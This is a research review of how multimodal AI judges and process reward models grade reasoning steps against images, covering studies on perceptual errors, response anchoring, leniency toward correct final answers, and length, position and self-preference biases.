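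In October 2026, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* reported an overall score of 62.2 for its evaluator, 2.4 points above a standard process reward model trained on the same data. The paper calls this score micro-F1, which usually equals accuracy when there are two labels. If it does here, labeling every step correct would score 68.3, higher than the evaluator. The paper may define the term differently, but the score should not be ranked with the macro-F1 scores above.

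### Agreement on whole responses

Researchers measured agreement on whole responses before they measured it on steps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 11 models on images from 14 datasets, including photographs, charts and mathematics problems. Six of the researchers graded the same responses as the judges. The best judge, GPT-4V, did very differently on three tasks:

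- When it chose the better of two responses, it agreed with people 77% of the time if ties were left out and 64% if they were included.
- When it scored single responses from 1 to 5, its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with those of people, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relation.
- When it ranked several responses, its order differed from the human one by 0.36 on a scale where 0 means identical.

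An earlier Gemini model's single scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human graders, largely because it gave most responses about 4 out of 5. Wang and colleagues later found a similar tendency to pass most steps. This leniency matters less in comparisons, where the judge has to prefer one response or declare a tie. Grading a step is more like scoring a single response, so the 77% for comparisons is a poor guide to how well GPT-4V would have graded steps.

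These results are now mainly of historical interest, but some researchers still use judges from that period. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade descriptions of charts from scientific papers. The judge received the chart, an expert's description and a checklist. A program turned the judge's findings into a score out of 100, and one major error in describing a bar chart lowered the score by about 7 points.

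To check the judge, three people scored 120 descriptions of 30 charts, written by four models. Two people independently scored 39 of these descriptions and agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.91, and their scores differed by 7.6 points on average, or about one major error.

GPT-4o ranked the four models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.80. With only four models, this means the two rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent models. A random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. On individual descriptions, the rank correlation with people was 0.58 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for another judge, Mistral Large 3, compared with 0.87 between two people.

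On average, GPT-4o also scored the descriptions 15 points lower than people did. The gap was 9.4 points for Gemma 3 27B and 25.6 for GPT-5.2. The rank correlation was below 1, so at least two models changed places in the ranking, although Oamen and colleagues argue that such uneven gaps leave it unchanged.

Human scores can't exceed 100, so the figure for GPT-5.2 means that GPT-4o gave it an average of 74.4 or less on these 30 charts. Yet GPT-4o's published average for GPT-5.2 over all 250 charts is 91.6. Either the 30 charts were unusually hard, or the scoring differed between the check and the main results.

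### What the judge misses

The totals hide large differences between types of error. The table shows how many of the 120 descriptions people and GPT-4o marked as having each type. Agreement and kappa are calculated from these counts.

| Type of error | People | GPT-4o | Both | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any accuracy error | 90 | 118 | 90 | 77% | 0.10 |
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 | 66% | 0.34 |
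| Colour, label or value matched to the wrong element | 68 | 78 | 51 | 63% | 0.24 |
| Fabricated content | 30 | 3 | 2 | 76% | 0.08 |
| Chart's purpose missing | 1 | 79 | 1 | 35% | 0.01 |

GPT-4o found only 2 of the 30 descriptions in which people saw fabricated content, a recall of 0.07. It still agreed with people about fabrication 76% of the time, because most descriptions contained none and GPT-4o almost never reported any. A judge that never reported fabrication would agree with them 75% of the time.

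The first row shows the opposite problem, where the judge flags too many descriptions. Oamen and colleagues report that GPT-4o caught every description that had an accuracy error, but it marked 118 of the 120 descriptions as having one. It did best on wrong numbers, which it could compare directly with the expert's description.

Oamen and colleagues say the judge misses fabrications because it accepts plausible inventions as valid. A checklist may add to the problem because it directs the judge to things the description should contain. For example, a checklist for the thermometer photo might include the reading, but it would not include a second thermometer that a model had invented. The focus on expected content probably also explains why GPT-4o reported so many omissions that people did not mind.

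The results suggest that a developer using a model to grade steps should separately measure what share of invented visual details the judge catches, either by inserting some into correct solutions or by having people find them. These errors are too rare to affect overall accuracy much, but catching them is one of the main reasons to grade visual grounding.

### A newer judge and three people

*Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026) tested a newer judge, Gemini 3 Pro. The judge and three people scored three models' answers from 0 to 5, based on both the answer and its justification. The 280 questions covered text, audio, video and images. The table shows the average scores on the 50 image questions.

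| Model that answered | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.46 | 3.82 | 3.98 | 3.94 |
| Phi-4 | 2.20 | 2.66 | 1.80 | 2.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.52 | 3.28 | 2.28 | 2.32 |

The judge's average scores all fall within the range of the human graders' averages, and it ranked the three models in the same order as each person did. The graders differed by a full point on Qwen 2.5, so falling within their range is not a demanding standard. Averages over 50 answers can also match when the individual scores do not, as the result for GPT-4o on scientific figures shows.

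In Shih and colleagues' figures, the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored Gemini 2.5 above the human average in all four media, by 0.10 to 0.54 points, and Qwen 2.5 below it in all four. This differs from their description of the judge as slightly stricter than people, typically by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The judge may favour a model from its own family, although with three models and three human graders the pattern could have other causes.

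## Do judges use the image when they grade?

If a photo shows a thermometer at 80 °C and a judge accepts a solution step that says it reads 90 °C, the judge may have misread the thermometer. Or it may be able to give the correct temperature when asked directly but fail to use it when grading. Either failure could explain GPT-4o's low detection rate for visual errors on ProJudgeBench. The first requires better vision, while the second might improve with a different prompt or more training.

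### Misreading and response anchoring

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They call a judge's tendency not to penalise responses that contradict the image "perceptual judgment bias". They call it "response anchoring" when the judge can read the image correctly but still goes along with the response's description.

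To isolate errors of perception, a model such as GPT-5 first lists three to six visual details that the answer depends on but the question doesn't mention, such as a count, a colour or a position. It then rewrites a correct response, changing some of those details but keeping the format and logic intact. It also writes a worse version that adds faulty reasoning.

For the thermometer question, an altered response might give a reading of 100 °C and conclude that the water is at its boiling point. A reading of 90 °C would not qualify, because the researchers discard altered responses that still reach the correct answer. This ensures that the changed detail affects the answer. But it excludes errors like the one in solution B, and it lets a judge spot the altered response by working out the answer on its own.

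For the test, the judge scored correct and altered responses to questions from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. It made an error whenever it failed to score the correct response higher. The researchers also asked the judge the question directly. They attributed the error to misreading if the judge answered wrongly and to response anchoring if it answered correctly. The table shows percentages of all comparisons.

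| Judge | Correct | Misreading | Response anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

Response anchoring caused more than half of the errors for all three judges. The split is approximate, because a judge that answers the direct question correctly by luck counts as having read the image.

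Judges were over 80% accurate when the altered response contained both wrong visual details and faulty reasoning, but their accuracy fell by over 10% when only the visual details were wrong. A benchmark whose wrong responses also contain faulty reasoning will therefore overstate how well judges check images.

Perception-Judge-Flex-7B is a version of Flex-Judge-VL-7B trained further on about 3,000 sets of three responses: one correct, one with altered visual details, and one with both altered visual details and faulty reasoning. The judge received a reward of 1 for ranking all three correctly, less for a partly correct order, and 0 for the reverse order. Training cut anchoring errors by almost half and misreading errors by less than a third, so it mostly improved the judge's use of visual details it could already detect.

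Agreement with people rose much less, from 62.3% to 64.5% on pairs without ties. In a separate comparison, training on ordinary pairs of better and worse responses raised agreement to 64.1%, and training on pairs with altered visual details raised it to 64.4%. The altered details therefore added little beyond ordinary training.

Park and colleagues also describe the trained judge as comparable to GPT-4o at scoring single responses. They report an average correlation with human scores of 0.47 for the trained judge and 0.44 for GPT-4o. However, the trained judge's results on the 14 individual datasets average only 0.35, while GPT-4o's average 0.44, matching the published figure. The published averages for the two judges seem to come from different calculations.

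### Changing the question or the image

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping the response fixed and changing the question or the image that the judge receives with it. The benchmark has 1,804 samples based on 29 existing datasets, and the paper tests 26 models on it. The abstract lists the response among the parts that are changed, but none of the nine types of change affects it.

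The judge scores each response from 1 to 10 before and after the change. Five of the changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. Bias-Deviation (BD) measures how far it falls as a share of the largest possible drop:

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Here y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. The calculation leaves out responses that originally scored 1, since their scores can't fall. The other four changes should make no difference, and Bias-Conformity (BC) measures how stable the score is:

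BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Suppose a judge gives a correct thermometer solution a 9. If the score drops to 3 when a black image replaces the photo, BD is 6/8, or 0.75. If the score drops from 9 to 8 after a harmless change to the photo, BC is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. Higher is better for both measures, even though their names include the word "bias".

| Change | Measure | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
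|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | BD | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| No question | BD | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Black image and no question | BD | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated question | BD | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated image | BD | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Detailed caption added to the question | BC | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | BC | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
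| Harmless visual changes | BC | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Words from the question written on the image | BC | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Almost every judge detected an unrelated question, but many missed an unrelated image. A judge can detect a wrong question by comparing two pieces of text, but it must use the image to detect a wrong one. Even GPT-5.1, a strong reasoning model, lowered its scores by only a fifth of the possible amount when it had neither the question nor the image.

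The results for missing questions are harder to interpret. A response that describes the image accurately is still accurate without the question, so it may be reasonable for a judge to lower the response's score only modestly. That may be why Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.28 when the question was missing, despite doing well with black and unrelated images.

BD also counts falls in the score but ignores rises, so a judge whose scores vary at random will get a BD above zero. BC has the opposite weakness, since a judge that gave every response a 7 would get a perfect BC of 1. Lee and colleagues therefore also report how much each judge's scores vary between samples.

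A judge might reasonably decline to score a response when the image is missing, so Lee and colleagues ran a further test in which three judges could answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for 17% of samples. On the rest, its average BD for missing inputs fell from 0.22 to 0.15, so forcing it to give a score had not caused the problem. However, the test gave judges no credit for declining, which may often have been the right choice.

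### An edit the judge may have missed

A judge is more likely to miss a small edit than a black image. Suppose a step in a solution gives the wrong thermometer reading, 90 °C, and a researcher edits the photo to make that reading correct. The judge's verdict on the step should change from fail to pass. If it doesn't, the judge may not be using the photo, or it may have failed to detect the change in the liquid's level.

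Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, raise this objection and propose using two measures together:

- The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the share of verdicts that change when an edit makes a false claim true, minus the share that change when the researchers re-encode the image without altering its content.
- The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR) is how often the judge scores a correct solution above one with an inserted visual error. The image stays unedited.

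In the thermometer example, GEDR uses the original photo to compare a solution that gives 80 °C with one that gives 90 °C. VGS uses only the 90 °C solution and compares the verdicts before and after the edit.

The main theorem uses the gap between the measures to estimate how much less often the judge reads the edited image correctly than the original:

missed edits = GEDR − VGS − verdicts changed by re-encoding

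For example, the judge InternVL3-8B had a GEDR of 0.66 and a VGS of 0.29 on questions about charts, and re-encoding changed none of its verdicts. By the theorem, it read the relevant detail correctly in 66% of the original charts but only 29% of the edited ones. The VGS alone would understate how much the judge used the images.

The theorem depends on three assumptions. The image must affect the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of it matches the claim. The correct and incorrect solutions must be equally convincing as text. When the judge misreads the original image, its reading must not match the inserted error. The last assumption fails for yes-or-no details, because the only possible misreading is the inserted error. Two of the four datasets, with about half of the 242 test cases, have such details.

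"Reading" here means the value that the judge's verdict relies on. A judge that detected the edit but based its verdict on its expectations would therefore count as having missed it, so the theorem can't distinguish misreading from the failure that Park and colleagues call response anchoring.

The table gives averages over the four datasets for six of the nine judges in the study.

| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Missed edits |
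|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

GEDR was at least as high as VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, had the highest average on both measures.

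Khanbayov and Kurban found little evidence that the edits were simply hard to see. If they were, larger edits should change more verdicts. In a further experiment that varied the size of the edits to bar charts, three of four judges showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed a statistically significant but tiny increase.

### What an image-blind baseline adds

A judge that ignores the image can still pick the correct solution about half the time by guessing. Under the theorem, those guesses would count as correct readings. Llama 3.2 Vision's 0.48, for example, could be mostly guesswork. To get a baseline, the researchers run the same comparison without the image. Only detection above that baseline rate is evidence that the judge used the image.

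Testing judges without the image also reveals clues in the text. One dataset showed a map with a US state highlighted and asked for its capital. In an early version, judges detected nearly every "visual" error without seeing the map because both the question and the solutions named the state. Even after the researchers removed the name, the false capital was rarely among the four answer options, so a judge could rule it out from the text. Fixing this reduced the dataset from 48 cases to 22 and lowered the image-blind detection rates to between 0.36 and 0.64.

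Khanbayov and Kurban use a GEDR above 0.5 to identify false alarms, where someone would reject a judge for its low VGS even though it does use the image. They count six cases with a VGS below 0.20 and a GEDR above 0.5. Four of these have GEDRs between 0.51 and 0.58, which are not clearly distinguishable from 0.5 with samples of 16 to 104.

Their most striking example is Llama 3.2 Vision on the map questions, with a GEDR of 1.00 and a VGS of 0. But its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 after the edit, though individual scores rarely crossed the cutoff between pass and fail. This is a false alarm caused by the cutoff, not by an edit that the judge couldn't see.

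The best remaining example of the problem is Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, with a GEDR of 0.71 and a VGS of 0.19, but the study did not measure Claude's own image-blind rate. The objection is logically sound, and reporting both measures takes little extra work, but the study does not show how often a low VGS misleads people in practice.

The objection hardly affects the two earlier studies. Park and colleagues altered the response, not the image, as GEDR does, and MM-JudgeBias used black or unrelated images that are hard to miss. But the choice of replacement image matters. In Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 90% of its verdicts for a blank image and 33% for a mismatched one. In MM-JudgeBias, with extended reasoning on, its BD was 0.56 for a black image and 0.91 for an unrelated one. The two studies used different measures, and Khanbayov and Kurban's mismatched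 images may also have looked more relevant, for example one bar chart in place of another.

### Does the image add less than 5% to accuracy?

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested six judges with and without the image on VL-RewardBench, a set of difficult response pairs with human preferences. Giving judges the image raised their accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 57.9% to 61.1%. Khanbayov and Kurban also cite this result, as a gain of under 5%. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the image changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.9 points.

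The claim is accurate for those six judges, but the image could still have affected more than 5% of verdicts. If seeing the image corrected 12% of GPT-4o's verdicts and made another 9% wrong, accuracy would rise by only three points. With the image, GPT-4o scored only 11 points above guessing on VL-RewardBench, so the 3.2 points it gained are more than a quarter of that margin.

Judges can do fairly well without the image because the text contains clues. In about two-thirds of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, people preferred the response with more explanation and detail. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85% of those pairs but only 26% of the others, where choosing the more detailed response gives the wrong verdict. Zou and colleagues also show cases where a judge answered a question correctly when asked directly, then chose a response that contradicted its own answer.

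Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both responses against the image, merge the corrected versions into one text, and compare the original responses with that text. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench and from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Describing the image before grading, as Uppaal and colleagues' judge does, slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on both benchmarks. A general description may omit the detail the responses disagree on, while correcting the responses makes the judge check each claim.

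### Listing observations before scoring

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, apply a similar idea in a trained judge released in March 2026. MJ1 compares two responses in five stages:

1. It describes the images.
2. It lists the claims in each response that it can check.
3. It checks each claim against its descriptions.
4. It evaluates both responses on the task's criteria.
5. It gives each response a different score from 1 to 10.

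The descriptions come first because models tend to pay less attention to an image as they write more text. Kumar and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. They first trained it on examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning with the following reward:

reward = format (up to 0.2) + correctness (0 or 1) + consistency (0 or 1)

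A judgment is correct if it prefers the same response as the training label. To test consistency, the researchers swap the two responses, along with everything the judge wrote about them in the first three stages. The judge then repeats only the evaluation and scoring. If it preferred response A because A gave the correct temperature, it should now prefer B, which contains the same text. Before the researchers added the consistency reward, the model chose A about twice as often as B.

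The consistency reward mainly tests whether the order of the responses affects the verdict. A judge could earn it without looking at the image by always preferring the same text. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. But they found that before training, the model was most consistent with the correct images, less so with a blank one and least with images from other questions. Its accuracy fell close to chance with blank or wrong images, so with this prompt even the untrained model used the image to some extent.

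MJ1 was evaluated on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks. Only the reasoning task closely resembles grading a written solution. The other three involve generated images, including edited images and responses that mix text with images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
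|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |

MJ1 scored 18.5 points higher than its base model on average, a large gain for such a small model. Its 0.7-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro could be due to chance, and Gemini did better on reasoning.

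The prompt alone accounts for a small part of the improvement. On 500 pairs per task, following the five stages instead of reasoning freely raised the untrained model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. That is about a fifth to a quarter of MJ1's total gain on image editing and less than a tenth on reasoning, and the 1.7-point increase on reasoning could be due to chance. The rest came from training, but Kumar and colleagues did not train a version without the five stages or without the consistency reward, so it is unclear how much either contributed.

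## Which other biases shift a judge's scores?

Researchers test for bias by changing one feature, such as length, order or authorship, while holding correctness fixed. For example, doubling the length of solution B in the thermometer example while leaving its reading at 90 °C should not change a judge's grades, because the solution is no more accurate. Most of these tests compare whole responses, and many use text without images, so they are only indirect evidence about how judges grade visual steps.

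### Completeness and fluency

In *VERIFY*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on visual puzzles taken mainly from China's civil service examination. For 40 puzzles, three language models that received only text compared the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 with reasoning written by people and scored the match out of 10. People marked 6 of o1's 40 final answers as correct, yet its reasoning scored between 6.35 and 8.35.

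Bi and colleagues conclude that the judges reward completeness and coherence over correctness. They quote a wider range of 6.35 to 9.85, but the top of that range comes from comparing the human reasoning with expanded versions of itself, which should score highly. The human figure also counts correct answers, and sound reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. A fairer test compares o1's scores with the human reasoning's scores under the same conditions. o1 scored only 0.45 to 1.5 points lower, although it had failed 85% of the puzzles.

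To isolate the effect of completeness, the researchers added the final choice to the reasoning. The judges also had the correct answer, so they could tell when the choice was wrong. The table shows scores against the expanded human reasoning.

| Judge | o1's reasoning, without → with choice | Human reasoning, without → with choice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 6.80 → 7.60 | 8.00 → 8.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 8.10 → 8.35 | 8.65 → 8.80 |
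| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.35 → 8.15 | 9.85 → 9.25 |

The two DeepSeek judges raised the score slightly more for an answer choice that was usually wrong than for a correct one, while Llama 3.3 did the opposite. Deleting the final answer before grading the steps would remove this increase, but o1's scores were high even without it.

Judges can also accept an incomplete argument because they fill in the gaps themselves. In a text-only example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule connecting them. A formal verifier, a program that checks each deduction, rejected the step, while the model-based evaluators accepted it. Similarly, "the thermometer reads 80 °C, so the water is not boiling" leaves out the boiling point, and a judge that can supply it may miss the omission. Formal verifiers avoid this problem, but they only work where someone can write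 the argument in formal logic.

### Leniency after a right answer

As part of M-JudgeBench, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a test for cases like Solution B, which misreads the thermometer but gets the right answer. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, they took correct solutions to fairly easy visual questions and planted one error in each without changing the answer. The error was visual, logical or incidental, such as a copying slip. A multimodal judge then chose between the original and the altered solution. The table shows the percentage of times it chose the original, compared with 50% for guessing.

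| Judge | Visual error | Logical error | Incidental error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 96.8 | 97.5 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 97.1 | 70.2 |
| R1-Reward | 79.8 | 79.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8 | 58.4 | 41.3 |

On this evidence, a strong judge would nearly always prefer a corrected version of solution B to the original, but it might still pass solution B when grading it alone. GPT-4o chose correctly for 90% of the visual errors here, yet it named only 9.6% of visual errors on ProJudgeBench, where it graded one solution at a time. When two solutions are nearly identical, the difference between them (80 °C in one and 90 °C in the other) shows the judge where to look. Both solutions also have the right answer, so leniency towards right answers cannot favour either one.

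Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested that leniency directly in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, but only on text mathematics and with grades for whole solutions. They took correct solutions and introduced one of four flaws: a missing premise in the question, shuffled steps, a missing step or circular reasoning. The judge graded each solution from 0 to 3 and passed if it gave a flawed solution less than 3.

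All nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. But GPT-5 caught 51.6% of flawed solutions with right answers, and the best judge, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. People caught 74.5%, compared with 80.8% when solving the problems themselves, but they worked only on the easier problems.

Some of the flaws are debatable. People did little better than chance on missing steps. One supposedly circular solution about cars and trucks surrounds a valid condition, that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, with invented principles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which is generous but not absurd. None of the four flaws is a plain false reading like 90 °C, so the rates may not apply to solution B.

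The evidence about the cause is stronger. Sun, Yeo and colleagues replaced open-weight models' internal activations for a right final answer with those for a wrong one, which flipped a substantial share of verdicts. In their written reasoning, judges often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked or explained away the flaw, which suggests how the final answer affects the verdict.

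This complicates the advice to have a judge solve the problem before grading. In the small test by Zheng and colleagues, solving first helped GPT-4 reject wrong answers. But with solution B, the judge would work out "no", find the same answer in the solution and have less reason to check the thermometer. This is another reason to include the 80 °C reading in the reference. Hiding the solution's final answer may also help, but a capable judge can often infer it from the steps. Process reward models had similar failures, so training an evaluator on steps is not enough to prevent them.

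### Length

M-JudgeBench also pairs short solutions with long ones. In some pairs the short solution has the right answer, and in others the long one does. A judge that ignored length should do about equally well on both kinds. The last column below shows how often the judge chose the longer solution, counting both kinds of pair equally.

| Judge | Accuracy when the short one is right | Accuracy when the long one is right | Chose the longer one |
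|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 73% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 47.4% | 72.0% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 32% |

The direction of length bias varies between judges. GPT-4.1 favoured long solutions and Qwen3-VL-4B favoured short ones, so a general instruction to distrust long answers would make some judges worse.

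A third kind of pair contains a bare correct answer and a detailed wrong solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer in 23% of these pairs and GPT-4o in 4%. Chen, Yao and colleagues treat this as length bias, but they built the pairs from questions that all their solution-writing models had got wrong. The judges probably could not solve many of these questions either, and would naturally choose a worked solution over an unexplained answer they had judged wrong.

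Training on matched examples reduces length bias. Reinforcement learning with added pairs covering every combination of short, long, right and wrong responses raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on all the length pairs from 24.7% to 44.5%. Ordinary preference data raised it only to 26.2%. Even the best result is below the 50% expected from guessing, largely because of the bare-answer pairs.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank eight answers to each question in a text-only medical grading task. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking, after adjusting for which model wrote it and where it appeared. Some of that rise may be deserved, since longer answers can be more complete.

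### Position and length in chart judging

*Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open multimodal models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, as judges of answers and captions about charts. It measured position bias by swapping the order of two responses and checking whether the verdict changed. It measured length bias by checking whether a judge's wrong choices correlated with response length. It reports both measures for the ten models that usually followed the required output format. Lower figures mean less bias.

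| Judge | Length bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.5 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 76.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 71.8 | 77.0 |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 64.3 | 79.2 |

LLaVA-Critic-7B had the worst length bias but was the most accurate judge, as measured by agreement with GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, a larger model from the same family. If those two models also favour long answers, the bias would raise its measured accuracy. The length-bias figures are hard to interpret too. If they give the share of wrong choices that favoured the longer response, 50 is neutral and Qwen2-VL-7B leans towards shorter responses.

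The highest position figures, 77.0% and 79.2%, are too large to be explained by random inconsistency alone. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability p each time, regardless of order, its verdict reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The chart judges could also declare a tie, which raises the limit to 67%.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-choice version of this argument to text-only judges. Across four families of open models, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order of the responses changed. The rate for Gemma was 78.8%, which is consistent with a judge that picks the first response 88% of the time regardless of content. This bias mainly affects prompts that show several candidates, because a judge grading the steps of one solution sees no competing response.

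### Preference for a judge's own model or family

If a judge scores its own model's solutions higher than other models' solutions, those solutions may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own response with a "gold" judgment that stands in for the response's real quality. Another approach is to compare how different judges score the same response.

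Each figure below, from Awuni and colleagues, is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Family | Its answers, by its own judge | Other families' answers, by the same judge | Its answers, by other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Comparing the first and last columns shows that the Qwen and Yi judges have the same family preference, 7.6 percentage points. Comparing the first two columns makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge neutral, but other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. The average preference over all four families was 6.7 points, and it changed little when the researchers controlled for length, estimated quality and human graders' verdicts. The study used text-only questions and older models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

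In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that all twelve multimodal models they tested rated their own captions higher than the average judge did. Each model captioned 4,500 images and scored its own and the other models' captions, and the researchers put the judges' scores on a common scale before comparing them. The study used one-sentence captions, not reasoning.

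InternVL2.5-8B had the largest self-preference score, 3.02, which is close to the maximum possible with twelve judges. The score is measured relative to the spread among judges, so this judge stood out sharply from the rest but did not necessarily inflate its scores by much. If the other judges nearly agree, even a small difference produces a high figure.

Two other studies from 2026, both text-only, found no general preference among judges for their own model's text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed five older models' choices between human-written and model-written descriptions. Judges chose their own model's text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data were sufficient to reliably detect an effect of 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one remains possible.

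Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's picks without knowing who had made them. After controls for quality and strictness, and without two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the effect of a model judging its own picks was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

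The medical study by Ansari and colleagues found the opposite with recent models. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher among the eight than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the grading rubric, the average was almost the same, at 1.26.

These results are compatible if judges favour familiar writing. The models wrote much of the text in the medical answers but none of the story elements, which came from a fixed list. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge could predict text from its own model family much better than other text, and that accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

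A judge may also prefer its own model's answers, whatever their style, because it makes the same mistakes when grading. The medical study does not rule this out. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the rankings do not show whether a judge or its outside critics were more accurate. Familiarity can also help a judge, which may be why InternVL judges graded answers from their own series more accurately.

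### What the usual remedies leave uncorrected

Judging each pair in both orders cancels a simple preference for the first position. It also doubles the number of judgments and loses information, since Awuni and colleagues had to count a pair as a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. It does not correct length, completeness or family preference, because these depend on the text, not its position in the prompt.

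Judges' scores also depend on who they are told wrote a response. Chae and colleagues found that judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when told it was "your own selection" rather than one by "another language model", regardless of who had actually made it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that text-only judges favoured responses labelled as written by an expert, then a human, then a language model, then an unknown author. Hiding authorship is worth doing because it removes the influence of these labels and takes almost no effort.

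But judges can still see an answer's style. In the medical study, judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 positions when the names were hidden and by slightly less, 1.15, when they were shown. Żatuchin cites earlier work in which rewriting both responses in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. In step grading, however, the rewriting model may correct the error that the judge is supposed to find.

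Using judges from several families reduces the influence of any one family. Koyama and colleagues report that a weighted combination of multimodal judges had less model preference without becoming less accurate. But the results still depend on which judges are included. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed, compared with a balanced panel, when one judge came from the same family as one of the candidates.

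A panel cannot correct errors that its members share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on 1,000 text items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation]

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

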